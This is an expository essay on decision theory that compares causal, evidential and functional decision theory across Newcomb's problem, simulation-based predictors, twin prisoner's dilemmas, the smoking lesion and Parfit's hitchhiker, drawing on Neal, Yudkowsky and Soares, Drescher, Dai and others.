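Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) summarises his answer to this difficulty. Spohn holds that the agent made her decision before the prediction, even if she first considers the question after the box has been filled, because considering it only reveals a view she already had. Her decision can then cause the prediction in the ordinary way. Neal replies that this contradicts common sense, since people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

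Neal's reply isn't decisive if the predictor is very accurate. If the agent changes her mind at half past seven and the predictor foresaw it, something about her at seven already indicated that she would. Spohn could count this as part of her latent view. But that view would then have to include how she would respond to arguments she hasn't yet heard, which doesn't much resemble a decision. And if her thinking at eight only reveals what she decided earlier, it is unclear how a theory of choice could guide her at eight. A two-boxer could accept that her deliberation reveals an old disposition and still think she can't change that disposition.

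The repair also works only if the predictor responds to the disposition itself. A comment under Salamon's post describes a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot indicates a mental fault that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot indicates a working brain. An agent who intervenes on her innards takes both boxes, because changing her disposition would not change the dot.

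### Predictors that use statistics

Neal thinks discussions of Newcomb's problem go wrong because they say too little about how the predictor works. He describes a predictor that needs no new technology. It sorts people by facts such as birthplace, whether they have studied philosophy, and brain volume, and bases its predictions on how often people in each category take one box.

Suppose that 80% of people are in a category where 5% would take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55% would. A predictor that follows the majority in each category is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers if it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 14% of the first. It is then right about 77% of each. EDT recommends taking one box whenever this accuracy exceeds 50.05%. At 77%, the expected payoff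 is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both.

To collect its data, the predictor would have to persuade people that it was reliable before it actually was. It would also have to withhold some information from later participants, because if someone knows her category and how often the predictor expects people in it to take one box, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. In a story that Neal takes from other writers, a predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty.

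Private knowledge is a bigger threat, because a participant may have unusual reasons that she thinks the predictor's categories can't capture. Neal shows that the predictor's general accuracy can still apply to her, for example when she has no information that distinguishes one category from another. He needs only a realistic case in which EDT and CDT disagree, and doesn't claim that anyone will run the experiment.

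Neal then argues in stages for taking both boxes, beginning with the smoking lesion. Defenders of EDT often answer with the "tickle defence", which says that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, someone who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Neal therefore supposes that everyone wants to smoke and that the lesion instead affects which decision rule people follow. An agent then can't detect the lesion from her desires, and her decision is evidence about it. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because the lesion causes the cancer and smoking doesn't.

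His next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, and fills the box if and only if most people would take one box. Suppose a participant knows the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, thinks these equally likely, and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, her probability that most people are one-boxers rises to 80%, and if she takes both, it falls to 20%. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $800,000, and taking both has an expected value of $201,000.

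But everyone in the population finds the same thing in box B, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. This defeats the argument from riches within a single population. An evidential decision theorist could reply that populations with a majority of one-boxers are much richer. Neal considers a similar comparison for the prisoner's dilemma and answers that an agent has no control over which group she belongs to.

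In the original problem, the predictor makes a separate prediction for each participant, but Neal thinks this changes little if the predictor uses categories of people. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. A participant doesn't know which of these differences affect people's choices or which ones the predictor uses. Taking both boxes would be better if she knew the connection, whatever it is, so Neal concludes that taking both is also better when she doesn't know it.

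Neal suspects that people take one box partly because the causes are too complicated to imagine. He cites a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 40 people faced a version of Newcomb's problem. The experimenters told them that a computer program had made the predictions, and that 92% of one-boxers had found the larger prize, against 17% of two-boxers. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. But the program didn't exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do for a million dollars.

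He also argues that an evidential decision theorist would pay to learn whether she had the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, wasting her money. This seems to get EDT wrong. With the earlier figures, refraining without a test scores $892,000, while taking the test and then smoking scores $501,000 minus the fee, if taking the test is no evidence about the lesion. EDT would therefore advise her to decline even a free test, which is odd in a different way.

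His voting example is more effective. A conscientious liberal knows that most conscientious people are conservative, and that her own decision to vote is a sign that other conscientious people will vote too. Under EDT, it can then be rational for her to stay home, because her voting would be bad news for her candidate. Staying home may also be rational under CDT, but only because one vote rarely matters.

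An agent who intervenes on her disposition will agree with Neal about these statistical predictors, because a different disposition wouldn't change her birthplace or brain size. His argument is also weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares than against EDT, because they rely on predictions that depend on the agent's decision algorithm. However, the statistics come from other people's decisions, and some of those people may have reasoned just as the agent does.

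### When the agent may be the simulation

Statistics about categories of people can't correctly predict nearly everyone's choice. Neal points out that a choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces or the participant's pencil breaks while she is calculating. He thinks near-perfect accuracy about people would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts and surroundings, which is far beyond present technology. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and he expects even a good simulation would sometimes choose differently from the original.

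Neal argues that such a simulation, if possible, would be conscious. He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulated participant would remember the same life and see the same two boxes, so someone facing the choice couldn't tell whether she was the original. Andy and his copy, who hear the same recording in Yudkowsky's example, are in this position. Neal notes that he, Scott Aaronson and others had made the basic argument before. He finds it strange that many writers have described predictors that simulate people but have missed this argument. Lewis, for example, wrote in 1979 about predicting his own choice by building a replica of himself.

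Suppose that the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation, and that she wants the real participant to win as much money as possible whichever she is. Her act has different effects in the two cases:

- If she is real, the box is already full or empty, so taking one box instead of both loses $1,000.
- If she is simulated, the predictor will fill the real box if and only if she takes one box, so taking one box gains $1,000,000 for the real participant.

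The loss in the first case is the same whatever the simulation did, and the gain in the second is the same whatever the real participant will do. The expected advantage of one box is therefore:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT recommends taking one box without any change to its rule. The agent thinks her act may be what the predictor is about to consult, so she doesn't treat it as evidence about an earlier prediction. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the simulation is.

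Under EDT, taking one box leads by $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, which is nearly twice CDT's figure when accuracy is close to 100%. Neal explains that CDT counts the effect of one decision, while EDT also counts what that decision indicates about the other copy's decision. If both copies take one box, the real participant gets $999,000 more than if both take two, which is twice $499,500.

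The argument doesn't require a credence of exactly 1/2. If c is her credence that she is the simulation, taking one box is better whenever c × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × $1,000, which holds when c is greater than about 0.1%. But the argument does require that, if she is the simulation, she cares about the real participant's winnings. Otherwise her act matters to her only if she is real, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

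Neal accepts this but doubts that such indifference makes sense. The copies have nearly the same thoughts, and neither can be sure which she is. He also argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future. Still, many people who care about their future selves would not care in the same way about a duplicate. At a credence of 1/2, it is enough for her to value a dollar for the real participant at more than a tenth of a cent. An agent with no concern at all is unusual, but a decision theory should cover her case too.

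### Several simulations

If one simulation is unreliable, a predictor might run three and go with the majority. An agent is then simulated with probability 3/4, but her choice affects the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree. Suppose she thinks that each of her other copies will take one box with probability p. According to Neal, the expected advantage of taking one box becomes:

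−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

If she is sure that the others will all take one box, p is 1 and the advantage is −$250. She would rather take both, because one simulation choosing differently can't change the majority. Neal finds that the best policy is for every copy to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%. This earns the real participant about eight cents more, on average, than always taking one box. The policy is also stable, because a copy who became slightly more or less likely to take one box would have a reason to return to the original probability.

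If she is sure that all her copies will take both boxes, p is 0 and the formula again gives an advantage of −$250, so she takes both boxes too. The real participant then gets $1,000 instead of about $1,000,000. With one simulation, the causal decision theorist takes one box whatever she believes about the other copy, but with three she could settle on one box or both, depending on what she first expected the others to do. She would do better if she regarded herself as deciding for all the copies, but the argument includes no way to do that.

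Simulation also matters to Neal's treatment of Newcomb insurance, a two-stage problem from Ahmed's work. The opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the other box is empty. After choosing, but before seeing inside, the participant must bet on whether the predictor was right:

| | Predictor was right | Predictor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on "right" | Win $25 | Lose $75 |
| Bet on "wrong" | Lose $25 | Win $75 |

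If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, both CDT and EDT recommend betting on "right" once the choice is made. But whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" would have paid $50 more than taking one box and betting on "right". Ahmed uses this to argue that two-boxers can't fault one-boxers merely for missing a better result, because followers of CDT also miss one here.

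Neal replies that someone who used CDT to choose a plan for both stages would keep changing her mind, much as in Death in Damascus. Her final choice would depend on the exact timing of her thoughts, so only a detailed simulation could predict it. If the predictor runs such a simulation, she may be the simulated copy. Taking one box and betting on "right" is then the only one of the four plans that still looks best once she expects her copy to follow the same plan, and it pays close to $125.

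### Predictors that do not simulate, and the twins

The simulation argument works only if the agent might be a simulated copy, but a predictor can be accurate without creating one. A predictor who reads a simple program may be able to prove what it will do without running it. Neal's claim that near-perfect prediction requires simulation concerns human beings, whose thoughts are hard to summarise, so it doesn't cover every agent that can face a decision.

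Even for human beings, the argument depends on whether the simulation is conscious. Neal says that if it were a "zombie", something that behaves like the participant but has no experience, he would treat it like a statistical predictor and take both boxes. The agent would know that she was not the simulation because she was conscious. CDT would therefore recommend taking one box against a predictor that runs a conscious simulation and both boxes against one that runs a zombie, even if the two were equally accurate and offered the same prizes. A causal decision theorist may accept this, since the agent's act might fill the box in the first case but can't in the second. But if CDT's mistake was to ignore the predictor's accuracy, it still makes that mistake whenever the agent can rule out being a simulation run by the predictor.

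The twins are a problem for this repair, even though they are copies of each other. In Newcomb's problem, a simulated agent acts before the predictor fills the box, so her act can affect what goes into it. But neither twin's act causes the other's, so it doesn't help an agent to be unsure which twin she is. Defecting gains her 1 whichever twin she is.

Neal recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, which he compares to the impersonal Newcomb problem. In his version, Alice and Sue are embezzlers from the same population of criminals. Sue's choice may be some evidence of what Alice will do, but he thinks it isn't a prediction of Alice in particular, because it is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of the same type. That may be right about two people with similar backgrounds, but it doesn't apply to two machines running the same program on the same input, because you can tell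 from either machine's action exactly what the other will do.

An agent who cared equally about her own payoff and her twin's would cooperate, because cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises her twin's by 2, whatever her twin does. She would do the same for a stranger whose payoff mattered to her as much as her own, so her reasoning would not depend on the twins running the same program. If each twin cares only about her own payoff, both repairs leave them defecting and getting 1 each, though both know that they will choose alike and that cooperating would have given them 2 each.

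## Adding a node for what the algorithm outputs

If an agent supposes only that her own machine had acted differently, she has no reason to think her twin's machine would have too. She has to include a variable in her hypotheticals that both machines depend on, and the output of their shared program is the obvious candidate. Between 2006 and 2017, several writers developed decision theories around this idea.

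### From Drescher to functional decision theory

Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that it can be in a player's own interest to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even though this doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. His 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, began with determinism and described a choice as a computation that selects an action by working out what would be true if the agent took it. Earlier events determine the result, just as they do when a computer adds up a list of numbers, but the computer still has to do the addition.

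Drescher then defined a property that a state of the universe has if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being raised a billion years later. If he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had this property, he only has to raise his hand. He doesn't change or cause the past by doing so, but he can't sensibly raise his hand and expect the universe to have lacked the property. He concluded that people have a choice about some things they don't cause. By the same reasoning, someone facing Ahmed's Betting on the Past should take the second bet, although CDT recommends the first.

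Drescher supposed that both players in the prisoner's dilemma are competent enough to find the correct answer. Each can then expect the other to reach the same answer, just as two people who can add will agree on a sum. He admitted that he had no precise theory of what "would" be true if an agent acted differently, and called the theory in his book "modified evidentialist". He argued that agents can choose things they don't cause, but he didn't explain how to calculate which things.

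*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) restated the problem in terms of programs. A program S knows its own source code, receives an input X, and must return an output Y. Any program that calls S with X will receive Y, and Dai called the results "computational consequences". The choice also has "logical consequences" for programs that never call S, such as one that uses a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. Dai treated the physical universe as another program with S inside it, so S should return whatever output would lead to the best run of that program.

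This proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). It left two large gaps, because Dai assumed that S had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of each output, and that someone could translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

Yudkowsky put the idea into causal graphs. In his timeless decision theory, he added nodes for the results of computations and treated the agent's decision as one of those results. The agent first accounts for what she knows about the starting conditions of her computation, then intervenes on the node for its output. Dai thought this intervention made the theory "causal", and that his own was closer to "evidential" because he would condition on the output instead. According to the rule quoted in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), the agent treats her choice as settling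 every instance of her computation and every instance of other computations that depend on it. The rule therefore covers a predictor who models her without running her exact program.

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares simplified the theory and renamed it functional decision theory (FDT). They gave a general account of the dependence involved and a short formula for FDT. They also argued that FDT fits a mathematical framework Joyce developed for expected utility theories, and that it therefore differs from CDT only in which hypotheticals an agent should use.

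### Subjunctive dependence

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If the function's output were different, both systems would behave differently. The name comes from the subjunctive "were" in statements like this one.

They explain the idea with a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends causally on the display, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else. They therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. The two distant calculators depend subjunctively on the same sum, although neither display affects the other.

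Now suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Someone who knows they match can infer the colour of one from the other. But if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours are correlated, but there is no subjunctive dependence between them.

The coincidence makes this an easy case. The smoking lesion is more like two calculators that are pink because the same factory painted both. Even then, painting the Paris calculator green would leave the Tokyo one pink, whereas the value of 6288 + 1048 cannot differ between the two cities.

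The scribe example also shows that the definition is too narrow for its purpose. The scribe is copying a display, not adding 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow Newcomb's predictor to use a mental model or notes on scratch paper, so she doesn't have to run the agent's decision function. In these cases they rely on a broader test: what would be different if the output were different? But that is a counterfactual, and subjunctive dependence was supposed to determine which counterfactuals the agent should use. So the test doesn't help someone who is unsure whether a particular prediction depends on her algorithm.

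### The decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares's rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, which has to cover the outputs of functions as well as physical events. G is a graph of dependencies, including logical ones. The agent's observations are x, and a is the act she is considering.

The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears twice with different meanings. On the left, it is the act that the procedure returns. Inside the "do", it is a variable in the agent's model that represents whatever the procedure returns on those inputs. Because x is part of the variable's name, a new observation changes which variable the agent intervenes on. This matters when she has already seen an effect of her algorithm's output.

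Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a rule that didn't need G. They considered an operation that takes any mathematical claim and computes how things would be if it were true. For instance, it could compute how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are unproved claims about numbers.) But they don't know how to define such an operation. Conditional probability doesn't work, because it is undefined once the agent is certain that her algorithm does not return a. They therefore assume that the agent already has G, just as CDT assumes that she has a causal graph. She can then use Pearl's operation unchanged, by setting the algorithm node to a and recomputing everything downstream.

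FDT gives different advice in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, even though the two can have exactly the same probabilities once the variables are renamed. The difference must therefore come from the graph G rather than from P. Nobody has a general method for constructing G, which is a serious gap in the theory.

The agent can apply the rule even though it also looks circular, since her model contains a variable whose name includes a description of that model. She needs only the name and can reason without knowing the variable's value, just as someone can reason about "the thousandth digit of π" without knowing what it is.

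It may still seem that a model containing its own description would have to be infinitely large. A technique called quining avoids this by using one piece of text both as an instruction and as data. Here is an example in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will reproduce all of it, including the part in quotation marks. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which shows how to build data structures that contain and use accurate descriptions of themselves.

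They use the philosophical distinction between types and tokens to explain where the intervention falls. The word "here" contains two tokens of one type of vowel, the letter e. The agent's physical act is a token, an event that happens once in one place. Her algorithm's output on a given input is a type, because it is the same on every machine that runs the algorithm correctly. In CDT she supposes that one event is different, whereas in FDT she supposes that the output is different, along with everything that depends on it.

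The program running on her own machine is also a token, which is why "updateless CDT" still recommends defecting against a twin. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the logical alternative by imagining that all existing instances of the agent's source code had compiled differently.

Two copies of an algorithm can share an output and still act differently. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that an algorithm may return an instruction to toss a coin. Each copy would then toss its own coin, and the two might end up doing different things.

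### Newcomb's problem and the twins

Yudkowsky and Soares call their follower of FDT Fiona. In a slightly simplified form, her graph of Newcomb's problem is:

- Algorithm's output → Choice
- Algorithm's output → Prediction
- Prediction → Box B
- Choice → Payoff
- Box B → Payoff

She first sets the algorithm's output to "one box". Her choice becomes one box, the predictor foresees this with probability 0.99, and box B is full with the same probability. She then sets the output to "both boxes", and box B is full with probability only 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. EDT gives the same figures, but she obtained them by an intervention.

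Fiona can work all this out in advance, so she is nearly certain that she will take one box and about 99% certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares say she still doesn't take both because her confidence about the box depends on her algorithm's returning "one box". When she considers taking both, she supposes that the algorithm returned something else, in which case the box is probably empty. She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time to the predictor.

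A causal decision theorist will say the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed, in which case taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this means changing her act while keeping her algorithm's output the same. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They also argue that every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of the rule against choosing dominated acts. If the agent instead holds fixed the link between prediction and act, taking both boxes is worse. So the appeal to dominance restates CDT's method and doesn't independently support it.

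They are right about dominance, but this doesn't show that their own method is correct. The calculator comparison is more helpful. A calculator can display 3159 if a circuit fails, and Fiona's arm might likewise reach for both boxes when her algorithm has returned "one box". On a graph with an algorithm node, CDT's hypothetical describes something like this kind of malfunction, which Fiona can't produce by deciding to. Her deliberation can affect her act only through its conclusion, which is a reason to intervene on the algorithm node. A two-boxer can accept this and still say that her conclusion affects only her own act, since the predictor reached its conclusion earlier and by a separate process.

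In the twin case, setting the output again changes both actions, so a selfish agent who uses FDT cooperates and, if neither machine errs, gets 2 instead of 1. She doesn't need to care about her twin or think she can physically influence her.

### An opponent who usually does the same

Perfect copies are rare. In his 2009 talk, Drescher asked whether the choices of imperfectly rational people are linked strongly enough to justify cooperation, and said he knew of no satisfactory answer. An algorithm node provides an answer if the agent knows how strong the link is.

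Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their graph, the opponent's action has two parents, the output of the agent's algorithm and a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses it. With the payoffs from the twins case, the agent's options score:

- Output "cooperate": 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
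- Output "defect": 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

FDT recommends cooperating, though by a much smaller margin than with a perfect copy. If the opponent matches the agent with probability m, cooperating scores 2m and defecting scores 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better only when m is above 75%. At 70%, cooperating scores 1.4 and defecting scores 1.6, so an FDT agent defects.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Drescher's version of the dilemma, both players get $99 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The probability of matching, m, then needs to be only slightly above 50.5%. CDT recommends defecting at every value of m, because the agent's action has no causal effect on the opponent's.

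An agent may also be unsure whether her opponent uses her algorithm at all. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) handles this by adding a separate node for each algorithm that the opponent could be using. Suppose she gives a credence of r to the opponent's running her algorithm. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability s, whatever her own algorithm returns:

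- Output "cooperate": 2r + (1 − r) × 2s
- Output "defect": r + (1 − r) × (2s + 1)

Cooperating scores 2r − 1 more than defecting, whatever the value of s, so she should cooperate if she is more than 50% confident that they share an algorithm. If she is 60% confident and otherwise expects her opponent to choose at random, the two players match 80% of the time, and the scores are again 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

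FDT's recommendation depends on the source of the correlation as well as its strength. Neal's embezzlers might make the same choice 80% of the time because similar upbringings gave them similar temperaments. EDT would still recommend cooperating. An FDT agent would count only the part of the correlation that runs through her algorithm's output, and she would defect if no part did. To apply FDT to real people, we would need to know how much of their agreement comes from shared reasoning, which we can't infer from how often they have agreed.

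The same issue arises in elections. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* suggests that a voter should ask whether the benefit of her whole "cohort" voting outweighs the total burden on its members. Her cohort is the people whose decision algorithms are similar enough to hers that they will probably all vote or all stay home. Her answer will depend heavily on how many people she includes.

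### Smoking when the lesion changes the algorithm

In Fiona's graph of the smoking problem, an arrow runs from her algorithm's output to her act, but none runs from the output to the lesion or the cancer, because the lesion doesn't model her or predict her decision. When she changes the output, her chance of cancer stays the same, so she smokes.

This explanation may seem too quick, because the lesion affects what people want, and what they want affects what their algorithm returns. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by giving Fiona two possible sets of preferences. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Each set gives her a different decision function, and the lesion determines which one controls her act, though she can't tell which one she is running.

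Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and suppose that she does have it. When she sets the output of her function to "smoke", she changes her act only in the case where that function is in control. Smoking therefore scores p × $1,000 more than refraining. If p is 50% and she is sure that her other function would refrain, the totals are:

- Output "smoke": 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500
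- Output "refrain": 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

CDT's margin with the same probabilities was $1,000, because a causal decision theorist sets the act itself, whichever function is in control.

A lesion could also change how people reason, not just what they want. Suppose that people with the lesion run one algorithm, which returns "smoke", and everyone else runs another, which returns "refrain". Someone running the first algorithm considers what would happen if it returned "refrain" instead. People with the lesion would then refrain from smoking, but they would still have the lesion, because it determines which algorithm they run and doesn't depend on what that algorithm returns. So FDT still recommends smoking, and the explanation holds.

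FDT's recommendation changes if the order of events is reversed. Suppose a surgeon examines children, works out which of them have an algorithm that will output "smoke", and gives those children the lesion. The statistics could be the same as before, but the lesion now results from a prediction. If the surgeon is accurate enough, FDT recommends refraining, while CDT recommends smoking in both versions. An FDT agent therefore has to know whether the lesion produced the algorithm or someone produced the lesion because of what the algorithm would output.

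The more serious difficulty is self-knowledge. FDT's formula has the agent intervene on a variable named after her own model, which includes her preferences. If she can identify that variable, she can presumably tell whether she likes smoking, and so whether she has the lesion. For the earlier theory, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* likewise argues that an agent's liking for cigarettes would already tell her that she had the gene responsible, so smoking would give her no further evidence of it. Supporters of EDT use the same argument, known as the tickle defence. The same source concludes that an agent who can't observe her own preferences is outside the theory as formulated.

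Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that Fiona has no introspective access to the point where she intervenes, so it is unclear how she could apply the rule deliberately, though someone who knew about her lesion could describe what her function computes. FDT gives the answer most people want in the smoking problem, but its formula fits the problem badly.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They add that it is unfair to EDT, because in a population of evidential decision theorists nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. The correlation that deters an evidential decision theorist from smoking must come from people who decide differently from her. In a population of people like Fiona, the correlation would be real, because those with the lesion would smoke and the rest would refrain.

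### When the three theories must agree

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice whenever everything correlated with the agent's act is an effect of that act. The one exception they allow is her algorithm's output, on which the act itself may depend. In such cases:

E[U | A = a] = E[U | do(A = a)] = E[U | do(FDT(P, G) = a)]

The first two quantities are equal because the act is evidence only about its own effects, so conditioning on the act, like intervening on it, changes only the probabilities of those effects. The third equals them because the algorithm's output affects the payoff only through the act.

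Topper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner on a grid, which can move in four directions or suck up dirt. Its moves are correlated only with their results, so a designer could program it with any of the three theories. Most everyday choices are roughly like this.

The theories can disagree even without predictors or copies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Under EDT, taking the $100 is a sign that a cosmic ray has hit her, so she values it at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1, which confirms her belief. Under both CDT and FDT, the chance of a cosmic ray stays tiny whichever option she considers, so she takes the $100.

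The objection to EDT depends on an odd starting belief, since an evidential decision theorist who expected to take the $100 would take it. But the case shows that FDT is not just EDT with an extra node. Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT's hypotheticals preserve too many correlations and CDT's too few.

### Supposing a different algorithm instead

FDT requires the agent to suppose things that are mathematically impossible. If her decision function returns "one box" on a certain input, it could not have returned anything else on that input, any more than 6288 + 1048 could equal 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant that seems to avoid this. The agent supposes that she uses a different function, which is possible, rather than that her actual function, d, has a different output. She goes through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do with each, and copies the choice of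 the best one.

She runs into difficulty when she applies this to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has modelled d. If she supposes only that she is now running some other function f, the prediction remains whatever it was for d. Any function that takes both boxes will then look $1,000 better than one that takes only box B, as in CDT. To make the prediction match, she has to suppose that the predictor would model d and get the answer that f gives. But an accurate model of d gives that answer only if d does, so she is again supposing that d returned something it does not return.

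This argument is a little too quick, because she could suppose that she had been running f since before the predictor examined her. The predictor would then have modelled f, and nothing impossible would have happened. But this is the physical repair again, and it leaves her twin running d. She could instead suppose that every machine running d had run f, which is also logically possible, but she would first have to decide which machines count as running d, and she was supposed to get that information from G. Even this wouldn't cover a predictor who had a copy of d on paper and had proved what it returns, because the proof would still be correct if every machine ran a different program.

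## When the agent has already seen an effect of its algorithm's output

In a physical causal graph, everything downstream of an act happens after it, so the agent can't have observed any of it when she decides, unless the problem includes an oracle or a crystal ball. But an algorithm node can have effects before she decides. A predictor may have worked out years ago what her algorithm returns and acted on the answer, so she may already be looking at an effect of the output she is about to choose.

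### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

The best-known example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, should she pay?

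Under CDT, the agent should not pay, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT gives the same answer, because she already knows she is in the city, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. If she can foresee in the desert that she won't pay, she can't honestly promise to, and the driver will probably leave her there.

Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only box B when she sees that both are full. If she follows CDT or EDT and sees two full boxes, she calculates that taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000, so she takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory almost always find box B empty.

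Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, although each problem offers a benefit worth $1,000,000 to those who will give up $1,000 after receiving it. They suggest that the two stories draw attention to different things, or that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. If that moral feeling explains the difference, the hitchhiker case is weaker evidence for FDT than it seems. An agent who cares enough about keeping her word will also pay under CDT, so the case tests the theories only if she is entirely selfish.

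Given advance notice, followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to take only one transparent box. An evidential decision theorist would even pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knows that she won't see the boxes, she faces the original Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold, she expects only $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a supposedly rational agent can expect to lose by learning something. A supporter of EDT could answer that the information does not itself harm her, and that she loses because the predictor knows how she would respond to it.

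### Choosing an output for one observation

As FDT's formula requires, a new observation changes the variable on which the agent intervenes. Her algorithm has one output for the case where she sees a full box and another for the case where she sees an empty one, and her graph has a separate node for each. In a simplified form it is:

- Output if box B is full → Prediction
- Prediction → Contents of box B
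- Contents of box B → Act
- Output if box B is full → Act
- Output if box B is empty → Act

The contents of the box determine which of the two outputs controls her act. When she sees that box B is full, she intervenes on the output for a full box.

Let q be her probability of taking both boxes if she sees that box B is empty. If she sets the output for a full box to "one box", the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and she gets $1,000,000. The rest of the time box B is empty, and she gets $1,000 if she then takes both. If she sets the output to "both boxes", she finds box B full only when the predictor errs:

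- Output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Output "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the second total.) Taking one box wins by at least $979,010, whatever the value of q. The same kind of calculation favors paying in the hitchhiker's case if the driver is right 99% of the time about both payers and non-payers. An output of "pay" costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and an output of "refuse" costs 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

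The agent sees that the box is full, but much of her calculation is about an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that if her algorithm returned "both boxes" for a full box, she would probably be looking at an empty box, and the algorithm's output for an empty box would determine what she did. Schwarz concludes that FDT can't be a theory of what would happen if the agent performed a certain act. If she took both full boxes, both would be full, but FDT judges that option mainly by situations in which one is empty.

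### What to forget

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for the transparent boxes includes the observation that box B is full. Their calculation can't be using that observation, because it counts cases where the box is empty. If they did hold the observation fixed, taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more than taking only box B.

*Operationalizing FDT* (Hebbar, 2026) describes the choice behind this discrepancy, which is between two definitions of an intervention. Under the first, the agent cuts the arrows into the action node and sets its value. Under the second, she also forgets the values of everything downstream before setting it. In a physical graph, the definitions normally give the same results because she hasn't observed anything downstream and so has nothing to forget. In the hitchhiker's logical graph, however, "I am in the city" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and she already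 knows that she is in the city.

If she keeps that knowledge, she is safe whichever output she sets, and paying merely costs her $1,000. If she forgets it, setting the output to "refuse" probably leaves her in the desert. Hebbar combines this choice with the choice of whether to cut the incoming arrows:

| | Keep observed downstream values | Forget observed downstream values |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Doesn't pay | Pays |
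| Leave the incoming arrows | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

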